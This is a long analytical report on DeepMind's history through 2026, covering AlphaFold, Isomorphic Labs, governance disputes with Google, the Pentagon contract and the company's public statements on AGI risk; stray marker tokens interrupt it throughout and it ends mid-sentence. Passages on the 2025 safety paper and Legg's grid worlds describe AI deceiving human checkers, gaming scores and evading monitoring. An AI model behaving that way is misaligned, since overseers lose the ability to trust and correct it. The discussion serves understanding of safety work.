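DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021 and opened a free database of predicted protein shapes with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database had more than 200 million predictions, and by February 2026 it had 240 million, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). DeepMind counts more than 3 million users in over 190 countries.

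Hassabis likes to describe this as a billion years of PhD time, which he gets by multiplying 200 million proteins by five years each. The figure greatly exaggerates the work that AlphaFold saved, because nobody would have spent five years on every one of those proteins.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents and other records and estimated that 218,000 papers used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. In *AlphaFold* (2025), a post on the program's first five years, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues reported that just over 35,000 papers had cited it. Most of the 218,000 must therefore have drawn on AlphaFold indirectly, by building on other papers that used it.

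Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new laboratory structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a comparison group in structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

Hill and Stein found that laboratories across the field were producing new structures at almost the same rate as before. If AlphaFold had made its users nearly 50% more productive, the total should have risen noticeably, unless other researchers were producing less. Part of the difference may be that the most productive laboratories were also the keenest to adopt AlphaFold, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to allow for this by matching similar researchers.

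The best evidence that AlphaFold has had a real benefit is a change in what biologists study. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no known shape before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. AlphaFold seems to have drawn biologists towards proteins they had neglected. It also helped with laboratory work, because researchers could start from a predicted shape when interpreting their measurements.

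In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. His team had come second in the 2020 contest. The academy was honouring an important tool for chemistry and biology, and the award is not evidence for or against DeepMind's route to AGI.

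### A narrow tool for a broad mission

DeepMind gave AlphaFold a larger place in its story as the results improved. In his company update of December 2019, Hassabis listed the 2018 contest win alongside programs that played Capture the Flag and StarCraft II. In the 2025 post, he and his colleagues called AlphaFold 2 the "first major proof point" that AI can advance science, and the template for speeding up all of science. James Manyika of Google similarly called AlphaFold the first proof point of Hassabis's vision when he introduced their conversation (Hassabis and Manyika).

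AlphaFold's connection with AGI comes mostly from how Hassabis tells the story. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he states that DeepMind began as a laboratory "to build AGI" and presents games as a stepping stone. A listener could easily think that AlphaFold was an early form of AGI.

But DeepMind was supposed to solve intelligence first under its mission, and it predicted protein shapes without doing so. AlphaFold can't play Go, hold a conversation or suggest which protein is worth studying.

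The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against building AGI, used the Nobel Prize to argue for what he calls "tool AI". In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that controllable systems with specific goals could provide almost everything people want from AI, including medical advances, without the danger of a machine more capable than its makers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson take no position on AGI, but their conclusion helps his case. They suggest that AI can enable scientific progress when researchers apply it to a clearly defined bottleneck for which data already exist.

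The data were essential to AlphaFold. At $100,000 each, the 150,000 structures in the public archive would have cost about $15 billion, far more than DeepMind had spent in its first decade. Biologists built the archive over about 50 years and created the contest that showed who was making progress. A cleverer program without that archive might well have done worse than AlphaFold.

Hassabis offered a partial answer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he described systems like AlphaFold as "bespoke models" built on the same principles as general ones, according to Ranger's *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief* (2025). He is right about the principles. Besides the transformer, AlphaFold borrowed a training method from language models, in which the network learns by filling in missing parts of a sequence. A laboratory working only on proteins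 might have been slower to try these methods. This is a good argument for funding general AI research, but such research can produce useful methods whether or not it leads to AGI. The transformer, for example, came from work on improving translation.

A better reply is that narrow tools will run short of suitable problems. Few sciences have anything like the Protein Data Bank. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule out that AI was drawing scientists towards the questions it handles well, at the expense of others. Hassabis told Garfinkle that his drug company would begin with diseases whose biology scientists understand, and that Alzheimer's had too many unknowns to be an early target. Someone has to work out what causes a disease before a program can design a molecule to stop it. An AGI might be good at that, but progress on Alzheimer's could just as easily depend on experiments that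 nobody has done.

So AlphaFold supports Tegmark's position better than it supports the mission. It shows that AI can do important scientific work, which many people doubted in 2010, but it is a specialized system.

### Isomorphic Labs and the wait for a drug

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn DeepMind's work on proteins into medicines, with Hassabis as chief executive. In Davos in 2025, he said the company planned to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

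Isomorphic Labs had still not put a drug candidate into trials by 17 November 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). It had just raised another $5 billion, for a total of $7.7 billion. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described "positive preclinical results" for cancer and immune diseases. But it did not publish the data, name its first candidate or say when it would test one on people, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

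A delay of a year or so is common in drug development and doesn't mean the technology has failed, but it does suggest that knowing a protein's shape removes only one of many obstacles. Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug research had shifted towards the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. But their results were noisy, and their data came from published experiments, which would leave out most of the private work at companies like Isomorphic.

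Clinical trials will be a further obstacle. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual success rates as about 70% in the first phase, 33% in the second and 25% to 30% in the third. At those rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. As of October 2026, the US regulator had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI. An AGI might choose better candidates, but finding out how patients responded would still take months or years.

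Isomorphic Labs' main technical advance has come from more specialised software. In February 2026, the company introduced a drug-design engine that goes beyond AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2 that also models DNA, RNA and small molecules. In the company's own tests, the new engine correctly predicted how a small molecule sits in a protein about half the time on the least familiar cases, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic also says it uses AI agents to reason about biology, so more general systems may already be helping to determine what the specialised ones work on.

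### General-purpose models and mathematics

Mathematics has provided better evidence for the mission. AlphaProof helped achieve a silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit. This version had extra training in mathematics, but it was still a general language model, and it did better than the specialized systems of the year before.

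AI has since solved problems that, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solution. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI in October 2026, that beat the long-standing speed record for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. In November OpenAI proved that, in a standard model of computing, the minimum number of operations for n numbers is about n times the square root of log n. The familiar method takes about n log n. Ignoring constant factors, a million numbers would need roughly 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million. The same month, a proof found with AI confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

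These results support "solve intelligence" better than AlphaFold did. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 solved protein structures, but mathematicians had no comparable archive for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's main business is general-purpose models, and a system that can learn to reason in many fields and then settle an open problem in one of them is much closer to what Hassabis promised in 2010. Some of the best evidence came from a rival, which is slightly awkward for DeepMind, but its mission was a claim about intelligence that could be right whichever company proved it.

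The results give less support to the idea of solving intelligence *first*. These systems can produce correct proofs without being AGI by Hassabis's definition. If AI becomes more useful to science as it becomes more general, scientists can benefit at every stage, and it is unclear how much they would gain from the last and most dangerous one. Biologists would also have gone several years without AlphaFold if DeepMind had followed its mission literally.

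Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field because a program can get reliable feedback without a laboratory. In biology, DeepMind still uses specialised models for many tasks. AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome assess genetic mutations, and AlphaProteo designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. The AI co-scientist is the best sign that more general systems can help in biology too, but somebody still has to test its hypotheses.

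In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. A proof of an old conjecture is valuable largely because other people can use its ideas elsewhere, so if nobody learns those ideas, mathematicians gain little beyond knowing that the conjecture is true.

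This objection matters less in medicine. A patient would welcome a drug that works even if nobody knew why, and biologists use AlphaFold's predictions every day without an explanation of how proteins fold. It matters more for Hassabis's own ambitions, because he says he wants AGI in order to understand the universe. His test for AGI requires it to produce a theory, general relativity, which physicists value because it explains gravity as well as predicting its effects. An AGI that produced correct answers about time and reality would fit the word "solve" in DeepMind's mission, but Hassabis would still have to understand those answers to get what he wanted.

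## How concern about AGI's dangers shaped the company's governance

DeepMind's public case for AGI was mostly about science, but its founders privately spent years asking Google to put AGI under special rules and an independent board. They began asking before Google owned the company, and when the talks ended in 2021 they still had no board with real power.

### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later said the sale agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes".

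Another condition concerned AGI. One of Hodson's sources said that in the year before the sale, both companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior barristers in London. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company managed to build it. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

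The founders turned down more money from Facebook because Facebook would not accept their conditions. That is a good sign that they were serious about the conditions.

The agreement had a weakness, though, because the board's power over AGI would matter only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built it. Even Hassabis and Legg had different standards for what counted as AGI, and by Hassabis's standard, a system could perhaps do a lot of damage without qualifying. The ban on military use was much simpler because it covered everything DeepMind made from the first day.

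### One meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended, and both had pledged money to OpenAI before the end of the year. The board never became a working institution after that one informal meeting.

DeepMind wanted outside supervisors who understood AGI and took its dangers seriously. In 2015 there weren't many such people, and the rich ones were likely to have plans of their own. To supervise DeepMind, they would also have to hear what it intended to build, which a competitor would want to know.

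This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's report, four years later, that the Ethics Board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its technology. The contract may have stayed in force while the board did nothing, since there was no AGI for it to control. The group at SpaceX may also have been a wider advisory body than the contract's board. In either case, DeepMind had no outside board regularly checking its work.

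### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change who controlled the company. In talks code-named Project Mario, they discussed giving DeepMind a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would have needed the votes of two independents for a majority, so a lot would have depended on who chose them.

Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion gave the founders a weak alternative to staying, because the money would not have lasted long and Alphabet owned DeepMind's code and computers. The founders' strongest threat to Alphabet was that their researchers would leave with them.

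Outside the company, Hassabis was also discussing AGI with people who feared it. At the Asilomar conference in January 2017, where he sat on the panel about superintelligence, researchers drew up 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Another was that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". Anyone who accepted the second principle had a reason to object to Alphabet controlling AGI alone.

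In a 2018 presentation to Alphabet's board, DeepMind called for both a race to AGI and oversight. The two requests are consistent if AGI is both valuable and dangerous, and someone more careless would otherwise build it first. But they also conflicted, because the better DeepMind argued that AGI was close and would be worth a fortune, the less reason Alphabet had to share control of it. The call to race is also hard to reconcile with the Asilomar principle on cooperation.

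In November 2018, Google took over DeepMind's health division, which showed how little say DeepMind had over its own structure. The talks about independence continued after Suleyman moved to Google in 2019, but in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called them off. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had refused to let DeepMind become a separate legal entity.

Hassabis concluded from this that "safety isn't about governance structures", according to remarks to Mallaby that Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. But a board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and people who write rules years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He chose to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be "at the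 table" when a safety question came up.

Turner points out that Hassabis came to favor personal trust over boards only after Pichai had turned him down, which makes the view look like a way of accepting defeat. He still had a point that boards can fail. The SpaceX meeting had gone badly, and Sam Altman was back within five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. But this doesn't show that personal trust works better. A senior manager with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, as Turner says, and also has shares and friends in the company.

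### Legg's safety team

Legg worked on the danger more directly by leading DeepMind's technical safety team. Some of the team's early research dealt with programs that can earn a high score in a way their designers never wanted, a basic problem in reinforcement learning.

In 2017 Legg and researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published a method that replaced the score with human judgement. A person watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one in each pair. A second neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the program's reward. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement that would be very difficult to define in a formula. The two companies' safety researchers worked together on this even though Hassabis had been furious about the founding of OpenAI less than two years earlier.

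Later that year Jan Leike, Legg and others at DeepMind built eight small grid worlds to test programs for unsafe behaviour. Each program received one score, while a hidden score measured what the designers wanted. In one world, a program had to push a box aside to reach its goal. Pushing the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again, did not lower the visible score but did lower the hidden one. Two standard learning programs did poorly across the tests. This was not very surprising, since they had no access to the hidden score, but a real system would be in the same position if its designer forgot to specify something important.

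The work on human preferences was useful well beyond AGI safety, because AI companies later used versions of the method to make chatbots helpful and polite. That may help explain why the safety team outlasted the boards, since Google could benefit from the team's research without giving up any control.

Legg took the risk of extinction seriously, but in 2023, more than a decade after he co-founded DeepMind, he told TIME that there was nothing special about the methods it was using to make Gemini, its main product, safe. Like its competitors, DeepMind used a range of known techniques, and Legg thought it might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later.

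Legg talked to job applicants about AGI and its risks to see whether they were comfortable thinking beyond existing technology, which he considered "an important quality". An applicant who was excited about AGI rather than worried about it could pass. The large internal AGI group was a discussion group with its own message channel and outside speakers. Legg described its members as "passionate about AGI", and the group had no power to stop a project.

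### Safety or independence?

Mallaby's biography gives Suleyman the leading part in the governance talks and presents Hassabis as committed to them throughout, so Legg may have influenced the talks through those two. Legg had been warning about superintelligence before DeepMind existed, and by 2012 Hassabis was using a similar warning on Musk. Hassabis could have got the idea elsewhere, but he had been working with Legg for years by then.

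Suleyman may have cared more about who held power over AI than about machines escaping control. He had already set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's work with British hospitals. According to Hodson, one member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this exchange. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said the panel was a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. If Bracken's version is right, Suleyman wanted outsiders to have real power over Alphabet's use of AGI but not over his own division.

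Hodson writes that Hassabis tried to protect DeepMind's independence from the start, and safety was a convenient argument for it. A founder will get further with an owner by arguing that AGI is too dangerous for anyone to control alone than by asking to be in charge. Almost every safeguard the founders proposed would also have given them more freedom from Google.

The ban on military use is an exception, because it protected DeepMind from one kind of customer without giving the founders more say over budgets, products or research. The three independent seats in Project Mario also count slightly against the cynical reading, since founders who only wanted control would have preferred more seats for themselves. But Alphabet would never have agreed to that, so the proposal may have been the most they could hope to get.

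Both motives were probably real. If Hassabis believed that AGI was dangerous and that he would handle it more carefully than Google, he would have seen independence as a safety measure. But many ambitious founders think something similar, and outsiders had no way to check whether he was right.

### The Pentagon contract

For several years, Google's employees helped keep its AI out of weapons. In 2018 more than 4,600 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google did not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That year Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

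On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped both prohibitions. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon launched a service built on the Gemini chatbot that December, and that Google supplied AI agents to the department's three million staff for unclassified work in March 2026 and extended the arrangement to classified networks in April.

The new contract allowed the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports that Turner quotes, the parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google got no right to veto lawful operations and had to help adjust its safety settings when the government asked. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on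 military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Refusing the deal would have been risky, because the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal (Fortune, 2026), about an eighth as many as had signed the Maven petition, and this time the company did not back down.

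Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the contract. He wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google would insist on human control over the use of force and refuse to let its AI turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body would advise on contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. The body was far more modest than the Ethics Board of 2014, since Google's management could overrule it. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to junior colleagues and never gave him a verdict.

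Turner left on 9 June 2026. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

Turner also connects the contract with the danger of losing control of AI. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified military network, and Turner doubts that the military will have trained people to do it instead. If he is right, Google has handed over its most capable systems without one of the main checks its safety researchers rely on.

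### Hassabis's defence

Hassabis has defended working with armed forces several times. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that "our values and our intent has not changed", but that the world had. He argued that capable models were now available to anyone and that Western democracies were under threat. Two months later, Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied, and said "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He thought DeepMind had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he considered the company the best in the world. In January 2026 he reportedly told staff that he was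 comfortable with Google's position.

All of these remarks came before the classified contract, so they defend working with governments in general, and they are a weak defence of the terms Google accepted. Google can't weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini. Cyber defence and biosecurity would be good reasons for a contract limited to those uses, but this one isn't. The point about freely available models is stronger, because the military would still have had AI if Google had refused, though perhaps not DeepMind's.

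Google used to have a list of things it would not do, and Hassabis helped remove the two that mattered most here, so the claim that nothing has changed is wrong. He could reasonably say that the old rules no longer suited a more dangerous world, and at times he has said something close to that. But he would then have to admit that DeepMind had given up a condition of its sale.

Turner argues that if Hassabis's position at Google gave him much influence, the contract would contain at least one binding limit. Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, or Pichai may have overruled him. One contract, signed under heavy political pressure, is also limited evidence. But this was the kind of decision his position was supposed to let him influence, and Google reportedly got weaker terms than OpenAI, even though Google, unlike OpenAI, had made promises to DeepMind's founders.

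Google can still refuse some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Officially it lacked the resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such a review can stop a project with an obvious purpose, but it is much less useful against a contract that lets the customer decide the purpose.

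Some employees have since looked for protection outside the company's procedures. A group in London began a union drive in May 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and instead offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over Google's existing military contracts, not out of fear of an AI apocalypse.

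## What DeepMind's public statements said from 2010 to 2026

DeepMind's founders argued with Google in private about who should control AGI, but most people knew the company only from its website, its announcements and Hassabis's talks. If his interest in science shaped the public story, discovery should be the main theme throughout. If fear of AGI shaped it, danger should appear early and get a fair amount of space. If DeepMind told people whatever was useful to the company, its message should vary with the audience and with its position inside Google.

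### How the wording of the mission changed

In the Stanford talk published by McDowell, Hassabis recalled that in 2010 he showed British venture capitalists a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". People "were quite confused", he said, "but we really meant it".

The second step, solving "everything else," changed more than the first. DeepMind's 2014 home page left it out. Hassabis used both steps in his "Apollo programme" talk in 2015, according to IBTimes UK. At some point after the sale to Google, the company's profile on the careers site Escape the City had a softer version: "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." This wording replaces a claim about how powerful AGI would be with a claim about the company's intentions, which few people would ridicule.

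In December 2019 Hassabis wrote that DeepMind's mission was to answer the biggest questions in the world "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". The new wording put the purpose first and made intelligence the means, but he presented this as what the mission had always been. He did not use the term AGI.

By 2022 the company had settled on "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", the wording used in that year's accounts. The same wording appears in Lifeboat Foundation's undated copy of the company's introduction to itself, *Welcome to DeepMind*. The text almost certainly predates the merger with Google Brain because it uses the old company name. DeepMind named AGI in it and described it as a "more general and capable problem-solving system", so the company was open about its goal before 2023. It also promised to let safety and ethics guide the work, but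 didn't explain what an unsafe AGI might do.

The merger brought the biggest change to the stated mission. Google DeepMind's web page *Finding humour in AI* gives it as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the accounts for 2023 use much the same wording. The words "solve", "intelligence" and "science" are gone. Solving intelligence is a research problem that might lead to a discovery about the mind, whereas every large technology company builds AI. The new word "responsibly" does at least imply that AI can be built the wrong way. Pichai's announcement of Google DeepMind used similar language, saying that Hassabis would lead the development of "capable and responsible" general AI and that this research would help power Google's next products.

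Hassabis doesn't seem very attached to the new version. At Stanford he suggested the company might go back to the original sentence, because "by solve intelligence, we meant build AGI". He added that "everything else" now covered much more than science and medicine, including productivity.

### Ten texts compared

The table below compares ten texts from 2010 to 2026. This report has not yet discussed three of them. On 30 May 2023, Hassabis and other leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explained how DeepMind hoped to keep AGI from doing severe harm. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new body to test the most powerful AI models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a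 New Age*.

Stanford published its conversation with Hassabis on 18 June 2026, but it probably took place in May. The interviewer mentioned that Hassabis had spoken of "the foothills of the singularity" earlier that week, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* dates that remark to May.

| Date | Text and speaker | What AGI is for | Brain or games? | Dangers named |
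|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 | Hassabis, Singularity Summit talk | Mostly about how to build it | Brain | None reported |
| Oct 2014 | Company home page | No purpose given | Brain | None |
| 2015 | Hassabis, "Apollo programme" talk | Solving "everything else"; turning information into knowledge | Brain | None reported |
| Dec 2019 | Hassabis, anniversary post | Answering the biggest questions (AGI not named) | Both | None; safety research in passing |
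| Apr 2023 | Hassabis, merger memo | Social, economic and scientific change; better products | Neither | None; "safely and responsibly" |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, signed by all three founders | Nothing | Neither | Extinction; the whole text |
| Apr 2025 | Safety paper by Shah, Legg and 28 others | "Transformative benefits", in a clause | Neither | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks; most of the text |
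| May 2026 | Hassabis, Stanford talk | Science and medicine, then abundance | Both | A race that cuts corners on safety; economic upheaval; several long answers |
| July 2026 | Hassabis, essay | Drugs, energy, materials, abundance | Neither | Cyber, nuclear and biological threats, loss of control; two sentences |
| Nov 2026 | Company history page | Advancing science, transforming work, improving lives | Both | None; "safely and responsibly" |

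None of the five texts from before May 2023 mentions a danger, while four of the five later ones do. Hassabis did not write the two that give danger the most space. An outside organisation wrote the extinction statement, and DeepMind's safety researchers wrote the safety paper, with Legg as a co-author.

DeepMind's research papers also follow a different pattern from its public messages. Legg and his colleagues published their grid worlds for testing unsafe behaviour in 2017. The table would show DeepMind addressing danger before 2023 if it included that paper. The change in 2023 was in how the company's leaders spoke to the public.

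The promised benefits changed much less. In every statement by Hassabis on this list from 2015 onwards, he said that AGI or "intelligence" would answer large questions or solve large problems. This is good evidence that the science framing describes his public message accurately. He may have just found a message that worked, but he kept to it for more than a decade, with audiences as different as Google's guests, his own staff and students at Stanford.

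References to the brain did change. Up to 2019, Hassabis and the company used neuroscience to explain how DeepMind worked. In 2015 he spoke of adding long-term memory modelled on the hippocampus and of learning about consciousness and dreams along the way. The merger memo had nothing about neuroscience, and in 2026 Hassabis and the company mentioned it mainly when telling the story of how DeepMind began. This fits the change in the technology, since Gemini was based much more on the transformer than on brain research.

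The history page is weaker evidence than its date suggests. In November 2026 it still called Hassabis chief executive, though he had become chair three months earlier, and it listed Bard as a current experiment, though Google had long since renamed the chatbot Gemini. The main text must date from around the time of the merger, and it repeats phrases from the memo. The page does not mention danger, perhaps because nobody has revised it.

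### Who signed the extinction statement

The statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Forty days before it was published, Hassabis had told his staff in the merger memo that he was "incredibly excited", that the new unit would "get to that future faster" and that it needed to work with "greater speed". Readers of the memo could not have guessed that he thought AI might kill everyone. The two positions are consistent if he thought a careful laboratory should reach AGI first.

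By 31 May 2023, at least 33 people at Google DeepMind had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. All three DeepMind founders signed, including Suleyman, who by then ran Inflection AI. Several of the Google DeepMind signatories worked on safety, but the list also included Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer; David Silver, who had led AlphaGo; the chief information security officer; and a director of product management. Tallinn signed too, as did Yudkowsky, who had introduced Hassabis to Thiel thirteen years earlier.

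People could sign that sentence while disagreeing about much else. It contains no probability, date or explanation of how AI would cause extinction, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as easily as someone who thought it was 90%. The Center for AI Safety kept it short on purpose, because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The signatures of DeepMind's leaders are good evidence that they took extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but poor evidence of how likely they thought it was or what they would give up to prevent it.

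### Why DeepMind said so little before 2023

Legg, the founder most closely associated with the dangers of AGI, gave far fewer talks and quotes than Hassabis or Suleyman, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a Business Insider profile from January 2017. He was leading the company's safety work at the time, which had recently included a "big red button" for switching off a machine that behaved badly. Because Legg said little publicly, people heard about DeepMind mainly from Hassabis, who preferred to talk about science.

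In 2011, Legg told LessWrong, "Eventually, I think human extinction will probably occur", and said technology would likely play a part. He added that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. Journalists found the interview after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which may have taught him to be careful.

Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears About The Power Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the first remark, followed immediately by Legg's view that AI was the "no.1 risk for this century". It says that Legg "thinks the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race". His view of the risk gave that claim some basis, but the article leaves out the part about a million years, which makes a comment on humanity's very long-term prospects sound like a forecast about his own company.

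That makes it easier to believe Hodson's 2019 report that DeepMind was afraid of scaring the public with AGI. The founders clearly had worries they weren't voicing in public, since in the same years they used the danger of AGI to argue for independence in private talks with Alphabet. They chose who should hear about the danger, as one would expect if the third account is right. They may still have been sincere, since Legg had worried in 2011 that greater awareness of the risk might set off an arms race.

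By 2023 DeepMind had less to gain from staying silent about the danger of AI. ChatGPT had made powerful AI familiar to the public, and Hinton and Bengio were openly warning about it. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed the statement, so Hassabis could acknowledge the danger without making his company look more dangerous than its rivals. AI had also become much more capable, so a danger that once seemed decades away was now worth discussing for its own sake.

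### The safety paper of April 2025

In their paper, Shah and colleagues aimed to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to "significantly harm humanity". They grouped the possible causes by who or what was at fault. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack a power station. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, for instance by giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that satisfies human checkers.

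Mistakes happen when nobody intends any harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The paper deals mainly with misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, ordinary testing would reduce mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves out much of what worried Hassabis most at Stanford, the race between companies and countries.

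DeepMind's plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. In the second, engineers assume the training has failed, so they limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they didn't trust.

The paper stated the assumptions behind this plan. It said that there was no apparent barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and that it was "plausible" that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. It also said that AI might automate AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next.

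However, DeepMind's researchers assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. Safety researchers could then test each generation of models and learn from what went wrong before a much stronger one arrived. If AI instead went from a chatbot to something that could replace all human work in a single step, DeepMind's researchers expected that they would have missed a major problem. Learning from each generation in this way therefore depends heavily on an assumption that would be hard to check in advance.

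DeepMind's most thorough public account of the danger also left "novel risks from superintelligence" for future work. Legg had discussed those risks at the end of his thesis, and the AI risk community had worried about them since about 2000. The researchers postponed this work because they could test defences on systems similar to existing ones but not on a superintelligence.

Hassabis uses AlphaFold as proof that AI can benefit science, but Shah and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an example of how AI can go beyond what people understand, because its grasp of proteins "far exceeds that of any human". An AI system is hard to supervise on a subject it understands better than anyone. Alex Turner, one of the paper's core contributors, resigned 14 months later over the Pentagon contract.

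### The July 2026 essay

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, about three weeks before he stopped running the laboratory. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and compared it to the discovery of fire. He said it would help people find drugs, develop clean energy and create new materials, and could eventually bring an age in which resources no longer limited human progress.

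He turned to the dangers only after this, and named them in two sentences totaling 54 words, in an essay of roughly 1,300. He wrote that AI already posed problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He also wrote that "on the horizon" people would need safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves, a need that would come soon if AGI is only a few years away.

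The proposal itself takes up nearly half the essay. Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. It would work like this:

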